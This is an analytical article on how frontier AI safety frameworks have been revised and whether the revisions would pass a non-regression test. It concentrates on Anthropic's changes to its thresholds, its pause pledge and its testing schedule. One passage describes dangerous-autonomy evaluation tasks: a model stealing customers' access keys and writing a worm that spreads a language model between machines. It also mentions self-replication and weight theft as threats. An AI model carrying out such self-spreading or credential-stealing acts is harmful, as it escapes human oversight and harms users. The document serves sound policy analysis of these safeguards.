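# Would past revisions of frontier AI safety frameworks have passed a non-regression test?

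## What safety frameworks are and how they are revised

A frontier AI safety framework is a public document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models states which catastrophic dangers it tests those models for and what it will do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, building on an idea from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) collected every public version that could still be found and counted twelve companies with a framework. Seven had replaced theirs at least once, and Anthropic had done so eight times.

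The companies write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. Telling whether the promised protection has grown or shrunk therefore requires comparing versions, which is easier if you know what sort of promise a framework contains.

### The if-then design

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, described their general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, or delay deployment or further development until they are ready.

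OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers the capability to help people make biological weapons. OpenAI tests for this capability with questions about five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the agent. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that the test shows what the model can do. The threshold, which OpenAI calls "High", is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that crosses it needs safeguards against misuse, such as training it to refuse, monitoring what users ask, or limiting access to trusted people. It also needs tighter security, because a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can undo the refusals. OpenAI does not deploy the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk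 of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The threshold above "High" is "Critical", which a model reaches if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat. OpenAI's commitment for Critical models applies at an earlier stage than its commitment for High models. It undertakes to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

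In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky says the commitment is appealing partly because people can agree on it even if they disagree about how soon such abilities will arrive. It requires safeguards if and when the abilities arrive, and little more than some testing until then.

It is hard to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Developers instead use easier tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory work, and reason that a model that fails these is far from being able to do the dangerous one. They can't draw that conclusion if the model passes. Karnofsky proposed a buffer, in which developers act when tests suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.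 This still requires judgment. At OpenAI, test scores inform the decision, but it rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

### The main frameworks and their levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels US laboratories follow when handling dangerous organisms. Each higher level requires stricter precautions. ASL-2 was the baseline in the early versions. ASL-3 has two parts, a Security Standard against theft of the model and a Deployment Standard against misuse. They apply when a model reaches a capability threshold, for instance in weapons development or in automating AI research. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to meet the safety level they required.

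OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began as a "Beta" in December 2023. It rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of several tracked categories. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after mitigations, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Version 2, released in April 2025, keeps the High and Critical thresholds and applies them to biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

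Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model may pose severe risks. The first cyber CCL in version 1.0 was the ability to let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure. This framework started out looser than the other two. As Karnofsky pointed out, it did not specify which mitigations went with which level, and if a model reached a warning sign before the mitigations were ready, Google DeepMind would either pause work or "implement additional protocols".

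Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver have since published and revised frameworks of their own.

Many of these later documents stem from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below those thresholds. The deadline had a visible effect, with eight of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection issuing a framework, or a new version of one, between 3 and 17 February 2025.

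The signatories of the Seoul text also acknowledged that their approaches might evolve, and said they would be open about any changes and give their reasons in public updates. They did not commit to keeping later versions as strong as earlier ones.

### The versions so far

The table lists the labelled versions, up to September 2026, from the seven developers that have revised their frameworks. The dates come from Zhu's collection and agree with the version lists that Anthropic (2026) and Google DeepMind keep on their websites. The last column shows how each developer reported its changes. A redline is a marked-up copy showing every word deleted or inserted, a changelog lists changes one by one, and a prose account describes them in general terms.

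| Developer and framework | Version | Date | Account of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | first version |
| | 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | changelog |
| | 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | changelog |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | redline |
| | 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | prose |
| | 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | redline |
| | 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | redline |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | redline |
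| | 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | redline |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | 18 Dec 2023 | first version |
| | 2 | 15 Apr 2025 | changelog |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | first version |
| | 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | prose |
| | 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | prose |
| | 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | changelog |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | draft | 10 Feb 2025 | first version |
| | second draft | 20 Feb 2025 | none |
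| | final | 20 Aug 2025 | none |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | successor | 30 Dec 2025 | none |
| | update | 30 Jun 2026 | none |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 1.1 | 3 Feb 2025 | first version |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | 7 Apr 2026 | changelog |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 1 | 8 Feb 2025 | first version |
| | 2026 edition | Feb 2026 | changelog |
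| Naver, AI Safety Framework | 2024 edition | 17 Jun 2024 | first version |
| | 2.0 | 7 Jul 2026 | prose |

That makes nineteen revisions in a little under three years, five of them by Anthropic between February and July 2026. Version numbers are at best a rough guide to how much a revision changed. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended a single footnote, while the company called 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic began publishing redlines with version 2.2 and has released one for every revision since except 3.0.

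Two of the developers now keep a second document beside their safety framework, written with regulators in mind. Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is unrelated to Microsoft's framework of the same name. At the time, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. A commitment that disappears from a new version of a safety framework may therefore have moved into one of these second documents.

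OpenAI's entry in the table looks sparse, and a third version is on the way. In April 2025 the company wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before it reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level, while version 2 was still the current text. By then the company had promised a change, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that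 mostly dates back to 2023. In late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

### Who may change a framework

OpenAI sets out its revision procedure in an appendix to version 2. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and it may act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors may reverse Leadership's decisions where necessary, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year and "potentially" updating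 it, so it can meet this commitment without publishing a new version every year.

The companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has a more formal update procedure. Several named officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose an update, and the legal department runs the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI must publish a changelog with its justifications within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework's update clause does not require a changelog, although OpenAI attached one with twelve items to version 2.

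Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can elect some of the directors. Version 3.2 gave the Trust further powers, but these cover outside review of the company's Risk Reports, not the wording of the policy. The company also promises to log every change on its website and in the policy itself.

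Google DeepMind gives much less detail, saying on its website that it will continue developing the framework as it identifies new and emerging risks, without naming anyone who must approve a change. Microsoft at first committed to an explicit discussion of possible improvements every six months. Its 2026 edition changed this to at least every twelve months, which shows that a developer can also amend its rules for revising the framework.

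None of these procedures gives anyone outside the company a veto. Anthropic's trustees might count as outsiders, but version 2.0 entitled them only to consultation. The developers also presented their frameworks as open to change. OpenAI used the phrase "living document" in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and again in version 2, and Anthropic has used it to describe its own policy.

There is a decent argument for letting developers revise their frameworks. The tests were new, nobody had run a company under such rules before, and Karnofsky expected developers to try different ways of putting the commitments into practice and learn which ones worked. A framework that nobody could amend would lock in early mistakes, including thresholds set in the wrong place. But developers can also use this freedom to drop thresholds they find inconvenient, and the phrase "living document" covers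 both kinds of change.

### What the current text leaves out

The latest version of a framework shows what the developer promises today, but not what it used to promise. Microsoft's new interval is a small but clear example. "At least every twelve months" reads like an ordinary, responsible commitment, and a reader can't tell from it that the interval was once six months. The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but doesn't give the direction of the change. Zhu concludes that an auditor who works from the current text alone takes every unannounced change as the new baseline. Graders have the same difficulty, because nearly all published assessments score a framework as it stood at one moment.

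Earlier versions are sometimes hard to find. Anthropic and Google DeepMind list theirs, but Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. Nine times, a developer had replaced a file with altered text under the same version label. Most of these replacements corrected punctuation, links or a misspelled name, but Meta's changed which models its framework covered. In March 2025, the company replaced version 1.1 with another version 1.1 that omitted the words "match or" from its statement of scope, so that it covered only models that exceed the frontier, not those that match it.

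Readers can no longer compare versions of Anthropic's compliance document to check the changes the company reports. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three texts from the portal that hosted them, and Zhu could not retrieve them.

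## What a non-regression test asks of a revision

A non-regression test is a rule for deciding whether a new version of a framework is weaker than the one it replaces. A revision passes if the protection it promises is at least as strong as before.

The idea of non-regression comes from environmental and human rights law. Mitchell and Munro, in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, trace an early version to the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992, which discouraged its members from relaxing environmental rules to attract investment. The first environmental treaty to name the principle was the Escazú Agreement, which is open to the countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. Article 3(c) lists the "principle of non-regression" among those that must guide the treaty's members (CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, *Regional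 Agreement on Access to Information, Participation and Justice in Environmental Matters*, 2018). In human rights law, the principle comes from a general comment by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR, 1990), which called for "the most careful consideration" and full justification of any deliberately retrogressive measure.

For a safety framework, the test has six steps:

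1. Choose the baseline, meaning the earlier text against which to judge the revision.
2. Split the baseline into separate commitments.
3. Find what became of each commitment in the new text.
4. Judge whether each one grew stronger, grew weaker or stayed the same.
5. Combine those judgements into a single verdict.
6. Decide whether to excuse any of the losses.

Reading the frameworks takes most of the effort, but it leaves less room for disagreement than choosing a baseline, combining the individual changes into a verdict, and deciding how to treat excuses. Two careful readers can agree about every changed commitment and still reach opposite verdicts because they differ on these choices.

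### Tracing each commitment

Zhu's reading rules define a commitment as a sentence in which the developer binds itself to a practice, with a verb anywhere from "must" to "may". A plain description such as "we test every model" counts as strongly as "must", because the present tense in a policy document describes a standing practice. Zhu leaves out descriptions of the risks, reports of past tests, and definitions. Changes to definitions still need checking. If a developer redefined "severe harm" from a thousand deaths to ten thousand, the sentences that use the phrase would read the same but apply to fewer cases.

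The successor of an old commitment is the passage in the new text that deals with the same matter, even if its number or wording has changed. Zhu records a relocation if the commitment remains only in a companion document or in a list of non-binding recommendations, and a removal if it no longer appears anywhere.

It can be hard to tell whether deleting a sentence weakens a document. JD Supra's *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits* reports a case that raised this question about a water pollution permit. The renewed permit no longer contained an open-ended obligation about the state of the water that received the discharge. An environmental group argued that the deletion weakened the permit, but the court disagreed, because the permit still set enforceable limits on the discharge itself. Safety frameworks also contain open-ended sentences, such as a promise to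 keep risks acceptable, alongside specific thresholds. By the court's reasoning, a developer that deleted the general promise but kept the thresholds would not have weakened its framework. That seems too lenient if only the general promise covered dangers nobody had listed.

Zhu judges the direction of a change on six dimensions. A revision could weaken the following invented commitment in at least six ways: "Before release, outside experts will test each model for biological and cyber capabilities, and we will publish the results. If a model gives novices meaningful help with a weapon, we will withhold it."

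| Dimension | A weaker successor |
|---|---|
| Scope | The experts test for biological capabilities only |
| Threshold | "Meaningful help" becomes "decisive help" |
| Actor | The developer's own staff do the testing |
| Strength of obligation | "Will test" becomes "may test" |
| Disclosure | The developer publishes a summary of the results |
| Consequence | The developer releases the model with extra monitoring |

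Zhu ranks the strength of obligations from "must" and "will", through "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", down to "recommend". For scope, dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" counts as a narrowing, because the listed items are part of what the commitment covers. This does not apply to items that follow "for example", which only illustrate the rule.

Even when a commitment is a number, whether a revision counts as a regression can depend on what the reader takes the number to measure. Mitchell and Munro give the example of Australia's 2020 renewable energy target, which the government had expressed both as 20% of electricity and as 41,000 gigawatt-hours. The second figure rested on a forecast of demand that proved too high, and the legislature cut it to 33,000, which was a regression in gigawatt-hours but not as a percentage. A capability threshold has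 the same ambiguity, since a developer can write it as a score on a particular test or as the ability that the test is supposed to detect. If the test turns out to be too easy and the developer raises the score that triggers safeguards, the threshold has gone up if it was defined as the score but is unchanged if it was defined as the ability.

### Why some versions are neither stronger nor weaker

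One version of a commitment is clearly at least as strong as another if it is at least as strong on every dimension. But revisions often strengthen a commitment on one dimension and weaken it on another. For example, a revised sentence might assign testing to outsiders instead of the developer's staff, but change "will test" to "may test". The two texts give no basis for deciding which change matters more, so the versions cannot be ranked. Mathematicians call an ordering in which only some pairs can be ranked a partial order.

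Zhu codes a commitment as weakened, and flags it as mixed, if a revision strengthens it in some ways and weakens it in others. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments in Zhu's count, 54 carry this flag. The convention is cautious and easy to apply, but a reader who cared a great deal about outside testing could reasonably choose a different one. Whole frameworks raise the same problem, because a revision can strengthen twenty commitments and weaken ten.

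### Three rules for reaching a verdict

Under the line-by-line test, the strictest rule, a revision fails if it weakens any single commitment, whatever it adds elsewhere. American water law works roughly this way. When a permit to discharge pollution is renewed, the new limits generally may not be less strict than the old ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls this prohibition "anti-backsliding" in its manual for permit writers.

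This rule is easy to check because nobody has to weigh one commitment against another, but it treats all losses alike. Microsoft's longer interval between reviews would be enough to fail a revision, and so would the loss of a promise to pause development. A developer would also fail if it replaced a poor test with a much better one but ran it slightly less often.

Under the balance test, a revision fails only if its losses outweigh its gains. Australian labour law has a working example, the better off overall test (BOOT). When an employer proposes its own pay agreement, the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, identifies which terms are better and which are worse for employees than the industry's standard terms, then makes an overall assessment. Mondaq's *BOOT appraisal* describes the method as global, "not a line by line basis". Much of what the tribunal compares can be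 measured in money, a common unit that safety frameworks lack. The tribunal must also find that each employee is better off, so a gain for one worker cannot make up for a loss to another. A balance test for frameworks could include a similar restriction, so that better protection against cyberattacks could not offset worse protection against biological weapons.

Without a common unit, someone has to choose how much weight each dimension gets. Suppose a hypothetical developer revises its framework. It now tests for four kinds of risk instead of two, and it publishes fuller results. But it used to promise to pause development if a model crossed a threshold, and now it promises only extra monitoring. A reader scores the old and new versions from 0 to 10 on each of these three dimensions and tries two sets of weights.

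| | Old score | New score | Equal weights | Weights favouring consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 4 | 8 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Disclosure | 2 | 5 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Consequence | 9 | 4 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total, old text | | | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Weighted total, new text | | | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Verdict | | | pass | fail |

Both columns use the same texts and scores but different weights. The verdict reverses once consequences receive more than about 41% of the total weight, assuming scope and disclosure split the rest equally.

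In general, a revision fails if the sum of its score changes, each multiplied by the weight of its dimension, is below zero. If no score falls, the revision passes under any positive weights. If at least one score rises and at least one falls, some positive weights make it pass and others make it fail. The scores are also open to argument. If the reader had given the new consequence a 2 instead of a 4, equal weights would have produced a tie.

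The balance test can still be useful, but the reader has to fix the weights before looking at the revision, and should report how far they can move before the verdict changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a full scoring scheme with 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anyone could use it to score two successive versions and compare the totals. Zhu considered using an outside scoring scheme to trace changes but rejected it because it would miss changes to any commitment that the criteria did not cover.

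The core test avoids most of the weighing by naming three kinds of commitment as essential in advance: the risks covered, the thresholds, and the consequences of reaching them. A revision fails if it weakens any of these. They are essential because the frameworks are built on if-then commitments, and a developer changes such a commitment when it stops testing for a danger, raises the level at which it must act, or promises to do less at that level. Rules about who signs off a decision, or how often the company reviews the document, support the if-then commitment but are not part of it.

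One objection to the core test is that the supporting rules matter just as much. A firm promise to pause means little if the developer alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and publishes nothing about how it decided. The core test amounts to an extreme set of weights, in which no gain elsewhere can make up for a core loss and no other loss counts. A revision that deleted a dozen commitments on outside testing and disclosure, and added nothing, would pass the core test but fail the other two.

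In the example with the table, the revision fails both the line-by-line test and the core test because the consequence is weaker. It may or may not pass the balance test. Any revision that passes the line-by-line test also passes the other two.

### Which earlier text to compare with

The obvious baseline for a revision is the previous version, which is also the baseline for American water permits. The alternative is the strongest version so far. These baselines can lead to different test results once a framework has had more than one revision.

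Suppose a developer promises in its first framework to test its models at least every 12 weeks. The second version changes this to 16 weeks, but the changelog doesn't mention it and nobody notices. The third version changes it to 14 weeks, and the developer announces more frequent testing, even though the interval is still longer than the original 12 weeks.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
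|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between tests | 12 weeks | 16 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Judged against the previous version | | weaker | stronger |
| Judged against the strongest version so far | | weaker | weaker |

If each version is compared with the previous one, a reader can catch the loss only when version 2 appears. A reader who misses it then will record version 3 as an improvement, which it is, but only over version 2. Comparing each version with the strongest earlier one reveals the loss every time until the developer restores the 12 weeks. Using the previous version as the baseline would also let a developer lengthen the gap by a week at each revision. A reader who tolerated trivial losses would pass every revision, although the total loss might be large.

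The strongest-version baseline counts one old loss repeatedly, so it is a poor guide to what a particular revision did. There may also be no strongest version, because versions are only partly ordered. For example, the first might have the firmest consequences and the second the widest scope. The reader then has to assemble a baseline from the best form of each commitment, which produces a set of commitments that the developer never published together and might not have been able to keep. Stelling and colleagues built a similar composite across companies by combining the best practice on each criterion. It scored 54%, while the best real framework scored 34%.

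The previous version is the fairer baseline for judging a single revision, but the strongest earlier form of each commitment is more informative for judging the cumulative effect of a series of revisions.

### Excused weakening

A test that allowed no exceptions would count sensible corrections as failures. In 2005 the Czech Republic designed a solar power subsidy that it expected to yield 15 gigawatt-hours by 2010. According to Mitchell and Munro, the price of panels then collapsed, production reached 616 gigawatt-hours in 2010 and 2,182 in 2011, and consumers' electricity bills rose dramatically. The government cut the subsidy, which was formally a regression even though the original scheme had already produced forty times the expected solar power. Mitchell and Munro criticize the non-regression clauses in most trade and investment treaties for making no allowance for such cases.

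A weakening counts as excused if the developer gave an adequate reason for it or put something equivalent in place. The Hungarian Constitutional Court's review of environmental laws suggests how to structure this assessment. According to Sulyok (2023), the court first compares the old and new legal guarantees. If protection has weakened, it may then ask whether the change served a legitimate aim and was proportionate. The court accepts only competing human rights and constitutional goals as legitimate aims, so simplifying bureaucratic procedures does not qualify.

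Keeping the comparison separate from the excuse puts the loss on record before anyone discusses whether it was justified, so a persuasive explanation can't hide it. Whoever made the change should also bear the burden of justifying it. A UN special rapporteur quoted by Mitchell and Munro would require states to prove that they first considered all the alternatives.

An equivalent replacement is easier to assess than a reason, because the reader can compare it with the original commitment on the same six dimensions. A commitment loses little if it moves into a companion document with its wording and force intact. But if it moves into a list of recommendations for the industry, it no longer binds the developer, and the move alone can't justify that loss.

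The exceptions to a non-regression test may need a limit. The American rule on water permits contains a prohibition, a set of exceptions, and what the law firm Mitchell Williams describes as an absolute backstop. Even a permit that qualifies for an exception may not let the discharge violate water quality standards. The nearest equivalent for a safety framework would be a minimum that no reason could override. For instance, the framework could be required to keep some threshold and some consequence for every catastrophic risk the developer still acknowledges.

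### From a weaker commitment to weaker protection

It is tempting to go straight from "the developer weakened a commitment" to "people are now less safe". Between the two lies an argument with at least five premises:

1. The new text requires less of the developer than the old one did.
2. The developer was keeping the old commitment, or would have kept it when the occasion arose.
3. Under the new text, the developer does less.
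4. What it stopped doing had reduced the risk.
5. Nothing else made up the difference.

Comparing the texts can show that the new one requires less. The other premises needed to conclude that the revision increases risk are all doubtful. Outsiders often can't see whether a company keeps its commitments, and many commitments concern abilities that no model had at the time. A developer may continue a practice that it no longer promises. Some practices may never have reduced risk, such as a test too crude to detect the ability in question. New laws or better safeguards may make up for what the revision removed.

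Warwick (2019), in *Unwinding retrogression*, discusses a distinction in human rights law between normative retrogression, a step back in legal guarantees, and empirical retrogression, a step back in what people actually enjoy. Repealing a law that guarantees social housing is normative retrogression. Empirical retrogression can occur without any change in the law, if more people need housing and the supply doesn't grow. Similarly, if a developer leaves its safety framework unchanged while its models become far more capable, the same safeguards may give less protection, and a test that only compares versions of the text won't detect this.

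Warwick's discussion also shows why one might accept these limits. Proving an empirical step back takes data over a long period, during which the harm continues, whereas a reader can assess a text as soon as it appears, or even in draft. The case for not waiting is stronger when the risks are catastrophic. A weaker text is also a loss of a kind even if the developer's conduct stays the same, because outsiders have less to hold the developer to. As Stelling and colleagues point out, California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. It remains unclear what counts as a violation, but a developer is unlikely to violate its framework by breaking a commitment it has already deleted.

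The test should leave out motive. The UN committee's doctrine concerns "deliberate" retrogression, and Warwick finds it unclear whether this means a state must have intended only the measure or also the harm. Britain's austerity policies after 2009 were clearly deliberate, but no public evidence showed that the government meant to lower living standards. If the test required proof of intent to harm, hardly any revision of a safety framework would fail.

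### The hindsight objection

It may seem unfair to apply the test in retrospect, because the developers did not write their frameworks under such a rule. If they had known that someone would later hold them to every sentence, they might have written fewer and vaguer sentences.

Drafters probably respond to rules of this kind. Mitchell and Munro report that during UN talks on a new environmental treaty, New Zealand and Canada worried that a non-regression clause could lead countries to adopt lower standards to keep room for later changes. *Antibacksliding*, an article on the American water rules, advises permit holders to look hard at any limit before agreeing to it, since a discharge permit is equivalent to a contract.

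A revision fails a non-regression test if it requires less than the text it replaces, whether or not the developer promised to keep the requirements as strong. Breaking a promise is a separate question, which international investment tribunals have faced when governments changed the rules on renewable energy. They have usually held that investors cannot expect a law to stay the same merely because it is a law, and that a change violates their legitimate expectations only if the government had given them a specific assurance. Developers who called their frameworks living documents gave no assurance that the contents would stay as strong, so they could weaken them without breaking a promise and still fail the test.

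The test cannot show what developers would have done if the rule had existed in 2023. They might have kept their commitments, or they might have made weaker ones at the start. That uncertainty matters for anyone who wants to impose the rule in future. A line-by-line test against the strongest version so far would give developers the most reason to promise little, since they could never weaken any commitment they had made. A core test that allowed excuses would leave them more room to experiment.

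The objection is also a reason not to use the verdicts to rank companies. A developer that never promised to pause cannot fail by withdrawing the promise. In Stelling and colleagues' scores, Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. Anthropic has since made further revisions, any of which could fail the test. Cohere could not have failed, because it is not among the seven developers that have revised a framework.

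## Redrawn thresholds: Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0, which is hard to test for regression because it changed the policy's structure as well as its commitments. Both versions have a level called ASL-3, but the label means different things in each, so comparing the levels by name is misleading. Anthropic made two short revisions in 2025. Version 2.1 added thresholds in March, and version 2.2 changed a footnote qualifying a standard in May, days before that standard first applied to a released model.

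### From levels for models to levels for safeguards

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into levels. A model was ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of replicating itself without human help. Either ability required all the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had to have the security measures, then called "containment" measures, in place before it trained such a model, and the deployment measures in place before anyone used it.

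In version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), ASL-3 refers only to safeguards. A separate list of capability thresholds determines when a model needs them, and a threshold can require the Security Standard without the Deployment Standard. The list originally had two thresholds. A model crosses the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use such a weapon. It crosses the one for AI research if it can fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it speeds up AI development enough to fit two years of progress into one.

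This was partly a change of terminology, since Anthropic had explained in a footnote to version 1.0 that it used "ASL" mainly to name safety measures. But the new thresholds are also set at different points from the old level.

| What the model can do | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Help novices with CBRN weapons | ASL-3: containment and deployment measures | CBRN threshold: ASL-3 Security and Deployment Standards |
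| Make catastrophic cyberattacks much easier | ASL-3: containment and deployment measures | No threshold, only continuing assessment |
| Complete half of a set of autonomy tasks | ASL-3: containment and deployment measures | A "checkpoint": more testing, and an aim to be near the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| Do a junior AI researcher's whole job | At least ASL-3, perhaps ASL-4, which had no definition yet | AI research threshold: at least the ASL-3 Security Standard |

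The loss is clearest for cyberattacks. Under version 1.0, the ability to help with them could make a model ASL-3, and Anthropic could release such a model only after experts had tried and failed to get dangerous cyber help from it. In version 2.0, Anthropic moved cyberattacks to a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards, and promised to test for them either before or after deployment. It set no threshold, on the grounds that similar abilities might be useful for defence. Its changelog does not list the change. The old commitment was weaker in practice than it looked, because Anthropic had not yet developed the cyber tests that would have triggered it.

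### The pledge to pause

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy. Under version 1.0, if a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and analyse the risk. It could resume only after defining the next level and putting the containment measures in place, unless the analysis showed that the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause.

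Under version 2.0, if Anthropic needs ASL-3 safeguards and doesn't have them, it must "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve temporary measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If no temporary measure is good enough, Anthropic withdraws the model, or deletes the weights if the problem is security. It also must not train another model of equal or greater capability until it meets the Security Standard.

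The pause survived in a narrower form. The old rule required Anthropic to stop training the model that had triggered the warning, while the new one let it keep and even sell that model under substitute safeguards, with no deadline for the required ones. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* worried that this allowed more or less indefinite deployment.

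Version 2.0 is arguably stricter, though, for a model that already has customers. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would stop taking on new customers and look for serious risks among existing uses, and it expected that it would rarely need to withdraw the model. Version 2.0 requires Anthropic to either provide protection equivalent to ASL-3 or withdraw the model.

Anthropic did not really replace its promise about finances, committing only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. This loss matters more than its place among the procedural commitments suggests, because a company that hasn't budgeted for a pause will find it harder to begin one. The pause commitment itself remained until version 3.0 dropped it, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

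### Testing half as often, with no fixed margin

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts both the computation used in training and the gains from better algorithms. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements that engineers make after training. Anthropic aimed to set the tests so that they triggered while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of real danger. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model that fell just below the trigger on one test should not become dangerous before the next.

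Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger, lengthened the three-month period to six months, and dropped the sixfold margin. It also dropped the explicit duty to run the tests during training if the fourfold increase happened then.

Judging by its own rough figures, Anthropic could not comfortably have doubled the testing interval to six months and kept the sixfold margin. In a footnote to version 2.0, it informally estimated that improvements after training are worth a factor of three in effective compute per year, or about 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six. Suppose a model gains almost a factor of four from training, then a full interval's worth of later improvements before anyone tests it again. Its total gain would be about 5.3 (4 × 3^(1/4)) on the old schedule, which is inside the margin, and about 6.9 (4 × 3^(1/2)) on the new one, which is outside it.

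Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The company's review of its first year, published alongside version 2.0, gives this some support, because some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. But the only missed deadline in the review was missed by three days, which supports a grace period but not obviously another three months.

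In the same review, Anthropic also reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in version 1.0 without amending the policy. Version 2.0 removed the margin and the named tasks, so in all, three of the four rules that Anthropic found it had not fully followed became looser. The company said the science was too immature for confident predictions about a margin, which is plausible, and version 1.0 had described the size of the margin as an aim.

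Version 2.0 also improves on Version 1.0 by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements by outsiders. If Anthropic can't make that case, it must act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Version 1.0 required action only when a test triggered, so Anthropic was free to continue after an uninformative test.

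### The autonomy threshold

One of the autonomy tasks in version 1.0 required the model to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. Another required it to write a worm, a self-spreading program, that carried a language model from one poorly secured machine to the next. Each task was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

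In version 2.0, a broad ability to do software tasks of the same two-to-eight-hour length became a checkpoint. Reaching it requires Anthropic to test further, report on its progress and "aim" to be close to meeting the Security Standard. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed abilities at this level would not require ASL-3 safeguards.

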